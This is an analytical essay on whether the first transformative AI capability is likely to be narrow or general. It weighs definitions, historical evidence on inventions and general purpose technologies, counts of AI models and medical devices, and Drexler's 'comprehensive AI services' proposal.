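# Whether the first transformative AI capability will be narrow, and how transformative tasks can be specified

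## What "narrow" and "transformative" mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about what will first cause such a change. Some expect a system that excels at one thing, such as a branch of science. Others expect a general system, meaning one that people can use for a wide variety of tasks. Still others doubt that any single capability will be enough. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about definitions. Because "narrow" and "transformative" each have several meanings, two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the first transformative AI was narrow.

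### Why the order of events matters

Which transformative capability comes first affects how people should prepare. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this case at length. Early changes alter who holds power, how people think about AI and what tools they have, and all of this affects how later changes go.

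Forethought illustrates the point with three hypothetical paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress, and institutions much like today's suddenly face extremely advanced AI agents. Preparing for this means getting ready to automate AI safety research, and perhaps arranging a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. In a "turbocharged economy", before an intelligence explosion begins in earnest, AI systems take on larger and larger tasks across many industries, people learn by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability, and many workers lose their jobs. Useful preparation includes legal and technical frameworks for such agents and measures that keep power balanced among people. If "epistemics" come first, people come to rely on AI to find information, make decisions and coordinate. Those who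 use the right systems would then understand their situation better than anyone can today, so it makes sense to prepare now for ambitious coordination and to find ways of measuring which AI tools deserve trust.

Someone who thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work) is what ultimately matters may prefer to prepare only for that. Forethought replies that this is an implicit bet either on the silent path or on the same preparations being right for every path. The reply seems sound, but the three paths are illustrations without assigned probabilities, and Forethought says it is more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be.

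### Karnofsky's definition

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post that prepared the ground for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since become Coefficient Giving, to make risks from advanced AI a priority. His rough version counts AI as transformative if it "precipitates a transition" on a par with the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since this leaves a good deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a development meets if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

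- AI systems could fulfil, without human help, all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing another technology, and that technology ultimately gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, without human help and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or for more than half of world wages.
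- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, although neither strictly implies the other. The wording shifts between what AI does ("precipitates") and what it could do ("capable of"), which makes forecasts harder to settle.

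Only the description in terms of jobs and wages calls for very broad ability, and Karnofsky intended this. He contrasted his term with superintelligence, AGI and "high-level machine intelligence", which refers to AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Transformative AI might meet none of these definitions, because its impact could come from a fairly small number of domains where it outperforms people. One of his examples is AI that speeds up certain highly important areas of science but remains limited elsewhere. The definition therefore leaves open whether a narrow capability could come first. But a system that performs every function of a scientist unaided needs a wide range of abilities even if it works on a single technology, because it has to read the literature, form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results.

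In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it, partly because it sounds like talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the difference in scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more just after the first industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

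### Three levels of transformation

Many writers use "transformative" for less than this. To clarify the usage, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because so much depends on it that trying to eliminate it would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

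Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe a transformation along two dimensions: breadth, which is how many aspects of life and society the change affects, and extremity, which is how large the change is relative to the period in which it happens.

| Level | Kind of change | Historical analogue | Possible AI route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain or sector, such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare | Widespread AI surveillance; lethal autonomous weapons such as drone swarms |
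| Transformative | Practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life; a general rise in productivity is one sign | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Language models as a way of operating machines; systems that learn to make decisions from stored data |
| Radically transformative | As above, and extreme enough to change the measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks, or that automate substantial parts of science |

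Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to the radical level, which is stronger than "transformative" in the middle row. From here on, "transformative" without a qualifier has Karnofsky's meaning.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that two dimensions, breadth and extremity, allow more combinations than three levels can represent. They write that breadth and extremity often go together, and for practical reasons they kept to examples where they do. They also concede that some of their placements are debatable. AI surveillance is at the narrow level, but it could have much wider effects if it led to a robust form of authoritarianism, as could autonomous weapons if they led to an unprecedented conflict between great powers.

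The levels need not arrive in order, either. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether smaller transformations will precede larger ones, and note that people would have to prepare quite differently for a radical change if no smaller ones came first as warning signs. Forethought's silent path is an example of a radical change without such warning.

### General purpose technologies

Economists call electricity and the internal combustion engine general purpose technologies, meaning technologies that come to have many uses across the economy and prompt many further inventions. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a literature review by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, lists six characteristics. Such a technology develops together with a cluster of others that support it. It makes possible many inventions outside that cluster, typically including some that change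 society, politics and the economy. It has no close substitute, and it has a wide range of applications. It also starts out crude, often with only a few uses, and evolves, which makes it hard to recognise early as a general purpose technology. The electronic computer was clearly not one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but the date it became one is debatable.

Bekar and his co-authors also offer a wider definition, which requires only that people use the technology widely across the economy, even if for a single generic purpose. This includes the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. Neither definition requires an effect on growth or productivity, and lasers show why. Astronomers, shops and hospitals use them, and they made many later developments possible, but they fitted into the existing structure of the economy without the disruption that most general purpose technologies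 cause. A technology can therefore be general purpose without transforming society at the scale Karnofsky had in mind.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI already meets the three conditions economists commonly set for a general-purpose technology: it applies across industries, it keeps improving, and it complements other innovations. The paper supports this with a list of fields in which AI has applications, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

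It is also a claim about AI as a whole. A general purpose technology can consist of many specialised devices, as electricity does with motors, lamps and telephones, and AI could similarly spread through thousands of separate programs. Conversely, a single system that can do any task may change little. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that the generality of AI agents alone does not bring general change in society, which also requires improvement over time, spread throughout the economy and complementary inventions.

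### Four things that can be narrow

"Narrow" is also ambiguous, because writers apply it to an AI system, a task, a profile of abilities or an effect on society, often without saying which they mean.

A narrow AI system is one built for a single task or family of tasks. A standard example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the same company, rates AlphaFold as superhuman at that task, more accurate than the most capable scientists. A scheme by Morris and colleagues, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, grades performance and generality separately and classifies both AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish as "superhuman narrow AI".

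The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because users can adapt such models to other work, including predicting how proteins interact and designing certain peptides. These tasks are still closely related, and AlphaFold 3 cannot do unrelated work such as drafting a contract, so "narrow" remains the more natural description. But under the report's usage, fewer systems count as narrow.

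A narrow task is a limited piece of work, whatever kind of system carries it out. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, includes one to re-create a client's engagement ring as a 3D model with a different cut of centre stone. The agents that attempted it run on general models that also write software and edit video. The first transformative task could likewise be narrow even if the system that performs it is general. A very broad task, such as "do science", can also be mistaken for a narrow one because its name is short.

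In a looser sense, a system's abilities can be narrow if they are unbalanced, meaning that it is far stronger at some tasks than at others compared with skilled humans. A language model that is far better at mathematics than at office work has unbalanced abilities, but it is still a general system, and calling it "narrow" would put it in the same class as AlphaFold. Such unbalanced abilities are commonly called "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) connects this jaggedness to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI assistance substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

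Recent results from the Remote Labor Index show the same thing. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared each agent's work with that of a paid professional. The best model, Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the figure as 16.1% in July. Agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

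These figures will become outdated. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* introduced a newer model that the company calls the world's best at using a computer, the area where the Center found agents weakest. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are better defined and more self-contained than whole jobs, so a high score would not settle much by itself.

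Finally, an effect on society is narrow if it stays mainly within one domain, as in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level. AI surveillance that permanently changed policing but had little effect on the rest of life would have a narrow effect, even if it drew on many different systems. Conversely, narrow systems could together have the broadest possible effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that radical change could come from many separate AI services that collectively perform all economically relevant tasks.

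### The four views

The competing views about what comes first all concern effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, but they differ over the systems, tasks and abilities involved. On the narrow-first view, AI that is strong at one task or in one field will cause transformative change while AI still lacks many human abilities. On the general-first view, the first AI able to cause such change will be a general system, even if its abilities are unbalanced. On the view that AI research comes first, AI will transform how AI systems are designed, built and tested before it transforms anything else, and the resulting systems will cause the wider change. On the view that no single capability will be enough, the tasks that AI has not sped up will limit the gain from those it has. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* supports this last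 view with the economist William Baumol's observation that the weakest sector can constrain growth.

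## The argument from the history of inventions

One reason to expect the first transformative AI to be narrow is that most inventions are. A light bulb gives light, a cotton gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds, and neither is much use for anything else. The argument from history combines this with an observation about how inventors reach milestones:

1. Most inventions do one thing.
2. The first device to pass a milestone is usually poor at everything the milestone does not require.
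3. So the first AI to perform a transformative task, meaning a task whose performance by AI would be enough to bring about transformative change, will probably have its abilities concentrated on that task.

The premises support slightly different conclusions. If most inventions do one thing, we should expect a narrow system like AlphaFold. The premise that first devices are lopsided instead suggests unbalanced abilities, which a general system can also have, so someone could accept that premise and still expect a general system to come first.

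### What first devices are like

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, ran a study of discontinuities, which are sudden jumps in performance well ahead of the earlier trend. While working on it, Korzekwa noticed that the first version of a new technology almost always had very little practical value. He gathered examples in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022).

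The first transatlantic flight, by Alcock and Brown, followed the shortest reasonable route and ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to carry a message about as long as two tweets, and it stopped working after three weeks.

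Korzekwa attributes this to how engineers work. Each change to a design improves a few qualities, often while worsening others. To get a First World War bomber across an ocean, engineers have to put range ahead of almost everything else, including bomb capacity. Meeting every practical requirement at once is much harder, and engineers learn a good deal about how to make a practical version by building a minimal one. Theodore Maiman built the first laser, beating competitors whose designs had clearer practical value but were harder to get right.

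He describes three further patterns. First, progress usually speeds up after a major advance. For example, the greatest intensity available from artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser appeared in 1960. Second, lesser-known advances tend to come shortly before the famous one. Third, experts disagree about what will work until someone makes it work, and few of the researchers trying to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed.

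The post ends with a sketch of how AI would progress if it followed these patterns. Developers would demonstrate major new capabilities "in systems that are generally pretty poor", and rapid progress towards more valuable or more dangerous systems would probably follow. Before the demonstration, progress would more likely be accelerating than stagnant, and researchers would still be arguing about whether the capability was feasible. Under the right conditions, however, such as a multi-billion-dollar effort by a state, the first version could already be a major global risk or have very large strategic value.

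This supports the narrow-first view less than it may seem. "Generally pretty poor" describes practical performance, and a general system that makes frequent mistakes fits the description as well as a narrow one does. The milestones also differ, because an aeroplane can cross the Atlantic and still be nearly useless, but a task counts as transformative only if doing it changes society. An AI system that performs such a task has to be good at everything the task requires, which for some tasks is a lot. The pattern suggests only that the system will be weak in abilities the task doesn't require.

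Korzekwa acknowledged that he had not rigorously checked how broadly the patterns hold, and he meant the post to present claims more than to justify them. He had looked for counterexamples but had not analysed them statistically, and he considered his explanations largely speculative. He estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns was mostly wrong.

### Objections to the patterns

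He also acknowledged that the sample was biased. Most of the technologies had come to his attention as candidates for discontinuities, and the selection strongly favoured advances with a clear measure of progress. One commenter on the post took this further, arguing that computers, guns and mobile phones developed without sudden jumps and that AI might do the same, in which case the lessons would not apply.

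The author replied that this was basically right. His sample, and arguably the whole class of comparable technologies, relied on advances that happen at a distinct moment, and there may be no clear "first version" of an AI that changes the world. He added that penicillin and the Haber process, which fixes nitrogen for fertiliser, had turned out not to be discontinuities by the project's narrow definition, so the sample was not limited to sudden jumps. The concession still matters, because the premise about first versions cannot be applied if people cannot identify a first version.

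The same reader suggested that AI might resemble large ships and buildings, which are mostly bigger versions of things that already exist. The post had left out many such records because they seemed to reflect someone's means and desire to build something large more than any new method. The author thought the comparison was reasonable, and added that the heights of buildings had tracked the underlying technology very badly. He guessed that AI would be different because the capabilities people worry about are much more valuable than height, but he admitted that penicillin, which was also valuable, went undeveloped for a decade.

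Another reader objected that anyone can find such patterns by choosing the right technology, measure and period. This reader said the first transatlantic cable was immediately more than ten million times better than its predecessors, measured by the delay before a message arrives. Yet the same cable is one of the post's examples of a terrible first version, because it carried so few words a day. The starting point is also a choice, since a historian could date the first steam engine to the eighteenth century or to antiquity, when steam-powered contraptions already existed.

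The author replied that he was describing what usually happens, not proposing an iron law. Much of the objection still holds, because showing that something usually happens requires a count over a fair sample, and the post does not have one. The objection does less to weaken the reasoning about design, since a team that has to satisfy fewer requirements will tend to finish sooner, whatever measure one picks.

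### How many inventions are general

The other premise, that most inventions do one thing, is easier to defend. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar attribute the West's long-term growth to technological revolutions over the last 10,000 years, but they count only 24 general purpose technologies in that time, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Some of these, such as the factory system and lean production, are ways of organising work rather than devices.

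The number of general purpose technologies depends on where one draws the line. In *Economic Transformations*, his review of the book, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) wondered why ships are on the list and screws are not. Ships qualify because they can carry almost anything, but almost any mechanical construction can use a screw. Bekar and colleagues report in their later review of the field that some scholars recognise only two or three general purpose technologies since the industrial revolution, while others find a handful in every historical period. Bekar and colleagues see a continuum from very specific technologies to very general ones, with general purpose technologies at the general end.

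The premise holds whether the right number is 10 or 100, because both are tiny compared with the number of things people have invented.

### Counting inventions and weighting them

The premise doesn't account for the fact that some inventions matter far more than others. The most common kind of invention need not be the kind most likely to transform society. Suppose, for illustration, that 24 of every 10,000 inventions are general purpose and the rest are narrow, and that 1 in 4 general-purpose inventions transforms society but only 1 in 10,000 narrow ones does. About six of every seven transformative inventions would then be general purpose.

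| | General purpose | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inventions | 24 | 9,976 |
| Assumed chance of transforming society | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected transformations | 6 | About 1 |

Narrow inventions outnumber general purpose technologies by about 416 to 1, but the example assumes that each general purpose technology is 2,500 times as likely as a narrow invention to transform society. General purpose technologies therefore account for about six in seven transformations. They cause most transformations as long as each is more than about 416 times as likely as a narrow invention to transform society.

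The real ratio is unknown. The economic historian Alexander Field, in a criticism that Bekar and colleagues discuss, pointed out that some narrow inventions have had very large effects. The cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably raised productivity a lot, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but was only a slight improvement on earlier pens. Bekar and colleagues reply that their theory allows other technologies to have some of the effects of general purpose technologies, and that the pen is not one in their sense because it has many close substitutes.

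Hindsight also biases the list of general purpose technologies toward successes. A technology earns the label partly by having made other, socially transformative technologies possible, so those that had the potential but fell short are left out. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the right characteristics, according to Bekar and colleagues, but engineers had not made them efficient enough for widespread use. Someone forecasting AI has to judge a technology before knowing whether it will succeed, and should therefore include the likely failures. Including them lowers the chance for general technologies, perhaps to well below 1 in 4.

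Only two transformations in history match the scale of Karnofsky's definition, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If one of the 24 general purpose technologies led each of them, the rate for such technologies would be 1 in 12. With the hypothetical rate for narrow inventions unchanged, general ones would account for about two in three transformations. Two events are too few to estimate either rate, but the exercise shows that the rarity of general inventions does not by itself favour the narrow-first view.

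### The steam engine

Whether the steam engine was narrow depends on the date. Denis Papin and Thomas Savery built early steam devices that were nearly useless. Thomas Newcomen's engine was the first commercial success, but it was practical only for pumping water out of coal mines, and wind, water or muscle power was arguably better for everything else. Engines became good enough to drive locomotives only decades later, around 1800.

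Early engines produced a back-and-forth motion, which suits a pump. Most other machinery needs rotation, but Bekar and colleagues note that people had known for centuries how to convert one into the other. This old knowledge therefore helped make the engine general, once engines were good enough to be worth connecting to other machinery.

The history of the steam engine offers support to both sides. The first useful steam engine was narrow, as the argument from history would predict, but the engines that powered factories and railways were general. According to Bekar and colleagues, people often invent a technology for specific uses and are surprised when it becomes general purpose, as happened with computers and the internet.

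To apply such cases to AI, a forecaster must decide whether to consider a technology's form when it first appears or when it changes society. The dispute over transformative AI concerns the second, and in that sense the steam engine favours the general-first view. AI's current stage also matters. People already use language models for a wide variety of tasks, so AI is well past the stage of the early steam engines that pumped mines in its range of uses, if not in its power.

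### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a better case for the narrow-first view. They do one thing and permanently changed warfare and international relations. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that few people consider nuclear weapons or nuclear power a general purpose technology. The weapons were also useful immediately, which makes them Korzekwa's clearest exception to the rule that first versions are poor.

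He attributes the exception to the pressures on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb. Its scientists had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before they tested the basic principle. He thinks that without those pressures it would probably have been easier to build a test device first, which would most likely have been useless as a weapon.

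A reader objected strongly that a small trial version made no sense, because physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for an explosion, and obtaining enough was the hardest part of building a bomb. The author replied that a less useful device would have been much larger and heavier, and not necessarily weaker. For instance, calculations had shown that one simple design would be too long to fit on an aircraft if it used plutonium. Another objection was that Little Boy, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, was a crude and inefficient prototype that still far outperformed every conventional bomb.

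The author called this a fair point, but added that Little Boy contained about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which was a powerful reason not to proceed by trial and error. He compared the bomb with the laser, whose physical advantage over other light sources he thought was at least as large as that of nuclear weapons over conventional explosives. The first laser was still not very useful, he argued, because attempts were cheap and nobody needed the first one to be practical.

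If he is right, when each attempt is expensive, an AI capability is more likely to be useful as soon as it appears. That fits the exception his sketch makes for very expensive state projects. He also thought the history of nuclear weapons should make people more worried about AGI.

Nuclear weapons, however, belong to the lowest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels, where irreversible change stays mainly within one domain. They add that nuclear weapons do not seem to have led, at least directly, to more broadly transformative technologies. These weapons are an example of a narrow invention that was transformative in a weaker sense as soon as it existed, but not of one that caused change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

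### Inventions that improve inventing

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, sort inventions by their effect on productivity, or output per hour of work. Their paper, *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, adds a class of inventions that cuts across the division between narrow inventions and general purpose technologies.

Their example of an ordinary invention is the light bulb. As workplaces adopted it, people could see better and had fewer accidents, so productivity rose. Once every workplace had bulbs, productivity stayed higher, but the bulb no longer added to its growth.

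The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, is an example of a general purpose technology. Factories had driven their machines through belts connected to a central source of power. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy in all but the simplest arrangements. It also let firms reorganise the factory floor, which raised productivity again. A series of such changes can prolong the technology's effect on growth.

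The compound microscope is what economists call an invention of a method of invention. It lowers the cost of research and development, and according to Baily and colleagues, this produces a sustained rise in productivity growth. Their other examples include the telescope and the DNA sequencer. They also cite work by the economist Zvi Griliches on hybrid corn, where the important invention was a process for creating new varieties.

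This supports the narrow-first view better than the sheer number of narrow inventions does. A microscope does one thing, yet its effects spread to every field that uses what scientists discover with it. An AI system limited to one part of research could likewise have effects far outside its own field, as in Karnofsky's example of AI that speeds up certain areas of science. The comparison doesn't show how large those effects could be. The compound microscope dates from about 1620, and a lasting rise in growth can be too small to amount to an industrial revolution.

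The classes also overlap. Printing, computers and the internet appear as both general purpose technologies and inventions of methods of invention. Even the light bulb, which has a simple function, had wider effects, because the demand for electricity to power it led to central power stations.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both a general purpose technology and an invention of a method of invention. Their case is strongest on the technology's continuing improvement and weakest on its adoption by firms. They acknowledge that credible evidence of its effect on the efficiency of scientific research is still needed.

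If they are right, AI as a whole should be compared with the small group of technologies that includes electricity and the computer, not with inventions in general. Supporters of the narrow-first view can still argue that a specialised application built with such a technology might transform society. But the relevant evidence would then be the history of applications within a general purpose technology, and a count of inventions across 10,000 years provides little evidence about that.

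### Clusters of technologies

The argument also assumes that a single invention can transform society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence or consensus that any one technology has done so alone on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Those changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, possibly interacting with other features of society. In the scheme they adopt from the economist Robert Ayres, smaller transformations also came from clusters. The one he dates to 1860–1900, for example, involved steel, mechanised manufacturing, lighting, telephones and motors.

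Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions, takes a similar position. "A single technology, however powerful and versatile is not a technological revolution," she said in Timmerman Report's *Learning From History How to Think About the Technology of the Moment* (2023). She was not yet sure whether AI would grow into a revolution of its own, and said that AI and robotics might instead form a new "major system" within the existing revolution in information and communication technology.

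A single technology may still start a transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that one critical technology drove each of the two great revolutions, at least at first. The domestication of plants drove the agricultural revolution, and steam power drove the Industrial Revolution. Both are general purpose technologies, which would favour the general-first view. But steam's role is disputed. According to Mokyr, the book that counted 24 general purpose technologies treats steam power as a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution between 1760 and 1830.

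AI may not fit the historical pattern neatly, because it is arguably a method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore consider it plausible that one AI technology could bring about radical change, and also possible that several could do so together. If several are necessary, the last one needed could be a modest capability that is important only because the others are already in place, and a forecaster looking for a single impressive breakthrough could easily miss it.

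## The argument from specialised AI systems

Narrow systems feature heavily in the history of AI. The programs that beat the best chess players could do nothing else, though people had once regarded chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning and expected a machine to need something like general intelligence to master it. The same happened with Go and protein structure prediction, and some researchers expect it to happen with transformative tasks.

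### Ngo's observation

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, held a written debate in 2021. Ngo began by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. The chess algorithm is essentially useless for real-world tasks. Go required more flexible learning algorithms, but the resulting systems came nowhere near generalising to anything else. He thought the same was true of the systems for protein folding and the video games StarCraft and Dota.

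Ngo expected the trend to continue until after AI had become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research. He reasoned that memorising patterns and understanding the world lie on a continuous spectrum. To memorise more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, so its understanding of the world improves gradually. He admitted that he had moved towards this view only after the success of the GPT language models, which makes that success weaker evidence for it.

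He also distinguished between training on bounded tasks and open-ended training in rich environments. He thought open-ended training would take much longer to produce dangerous systems, because long-term feedback from the real world arrives slowly. He expected that AI trained on bounded tasks would already have changed the strategic situation significantly by then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted part of this argument. He could easily imagine AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before it ended the world. He doubted that the same was true of designing nanomachinery that factories made of proteins could build. He considered these different orders of problem and thought it no coincidence that only the nanomachinery offered a path to decisive impact.

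If he is right, the record is a biased sample. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself and get a clear result from every game. Researchers had already determined many protein structures by experiment, which gave AlphaFold answers to learn from. A task that would transform society may have neither advantage.

The record has also changed since 2021, with much of the progress in programming and office work coming from general models with uneven abilities, which still fall short of people in many ways, as Ngo predicted. His observation therefore supports the claim that AI can do a great deal before it matches people at everything more strongly than the claim that the first transformative system will resemble AlphaFold.

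### What counts of AI systems can show

A few famous successes could misrepresent the field, so larger collections of models are useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, keeps a database of more than 3,500 models going back to 1950. It labels a model "notable" if, for example, the model improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, received over 1,000 citations or was widely used.

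In *70 Years of AI*, Malik assigned each of 3,305 models from this database to one main domain. Language accounted for 47%, biology for 12% and vision for 11%.

These shares don't measure how many of the models are narrow, because a domain is a subject area that can include both narrow and general systems. Our World in Data's *Share of notable AI systems by domain*, which uses Epoch AI's categories, puts both chatbots and translation tools under language, although a chatbot can do many kinds of work and a translation tool does one. It can also count one system under several domains.

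The number of notable language systems has grown faster since about 2017 than the number for image recognition, games or biology, according to Our World in Data's *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years*. The change is sharper among the models that take the most computation to train. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The first of these played games, but by October 2024, 198 of the 221 listed were language models. Developers evidently now devote most of their largest training runs to language models, which people can use for many purposes.

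However, training computation is a poor guide to importance. According to Malik, AlphaFold 2 had 93 million parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that a model learns. That is about a quarter as many as BERT, a language model from 2018. Malik also found that almost all biology models used small or moderate resources. A forecaster who watched only the largest models could easily miss an important narrow one.

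The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-based medical devices that companies may sell in the United States. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts the total at 1,614 after the September 2026 update, with 76% in radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the number of new devices per year grew from 6 in 2015 to 335 in 2025.

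The list has grown much longer, but its devices are still concentrated in radiology. RAPS (2025), an association of regulatory professionals, described a study of the 903 devices on the list up to August 2024, of which 76.6% were in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a later study, which found few devices in many specialties that account for a substantial part of American medical care. Specialised AI has done best in interpreting images, and that success has not spread quickly to the rest of medicine.

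The FDA reviews each device for a particular intended use, so the list would look narrow whatever technology the devices used. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, identifies two triage tools cleared in early 2026 that are built on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. It also identifies a dozen other devices for which the evidence is less direct. It argues that the shift to foundation models goes further than the FDA's records suggest, because manufacturers describe new designs in familiar terms to make clearance easier.

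The FDA says on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that its list of these devices is not comprehensive, and that it will explore ways to tag devices that use foundation models. For now, the list is good evidence that narrow uses of AI are common, but weaker evidence about the models behind them. It also doesn't measure how much any device has changed medicine.

### Drexler's services

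*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the most detailed account of how specialised systems could together become transformative. Eric Drexler proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services that would eventually cover every task, which he called "comprehensive AI services". Many writers on advanced AI had instead imagined a single agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable.

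Shah (2019), summarising Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as delivering bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is a translation system, whose job ends once it has translated a text. Knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations, and in principle it could know far more than any person. It would still only translate, because developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency direct all of its computation to that task.

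Drexler next distinguishes learning a task from doing it. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Learning and performance usually go together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that doesn't need to learn anything further. A system that performs a task therefore doesn't need the machinery that produced it. Many copies can gather experience at once, as self-driving cars in a fleet do, and a central developer can use all of it to train the next version.

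He then applies the idea to AI development itself, which consists of loosely connected tasks such as designing training algorithms, constructing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these requires competence at everything. The argument that AI will take them over has three steps:

1. Suppose that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks bit by bit.
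2. The parts of AI development that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate all of AI development bit by bit.

Researchers had already begun to automate parts of AI development when Drexler was writing. By 2017 they had used automated search to find better training settings, learning algorithms and network designs. People still had to define what the search should cover, and he expected such work to depend on human insight for some time. But each improvement in the basic tools would help produce the next, so progress could accelerate without any system modifying itself.

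Creating a new service is also a task, so a service can do it. If no existing service could do a job, someone could request a new one, and the development services would train a system or combine existing ones. The whole collection could then be at least as general as a person, even if no part of it were.

Drexler expected this to happen before anyone built a unified, self-improving agent, for two reasons. Such an agent would be harder to build, because it would need all the abilities required for AI development and would also have to integrate them tightly and act autonomously. Developers would also have little reason to build one, since the services could already do anything useful that it could. Shah and other critics doubted this because they expected a unified agent to perform better once someone could build one. Drexler revised his view in 2023.

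The three-step argument is valid, but it assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every human task. It also does not establish which tasks AI will automate first. Drexler acknowledges that his model makes no assumption about the order or speed in which AI will automate development tasks. A supporter of the narrow-first view would need a further reason to think that some particular service will transform society while others remain undeveloped.

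Drexler mainly contrasts services with autonomous agents, and he explicitly allows for broad services as well as narrow ones. A general language model that answers a question and stops can count as a service, since developers can fix its parameters before release and each answer uses limited time and computation. The rise of general models therefore counts against the prediction that each task would have a separate system, but much less against the claim that AI would arrive as services.

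### Hanson on two kinds of lumpiness

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson considered how many tasks each service will cover. He distinguished two things that could be "lumpy", meaning that they come in a few large pieces rather than many small ones. Innovation is lumpy if a few big advances account for most progress. Hanson had long argued that it rarely is, and that one small AI project was therefore unlikely to race suddenly ahead of the world. Tasks are lumpy if one system can do many of them much more efficiently than separate systems can. He read Drexler as arguing that tasks are not very lumpy, and Drexler's critics as suspecting that they are.

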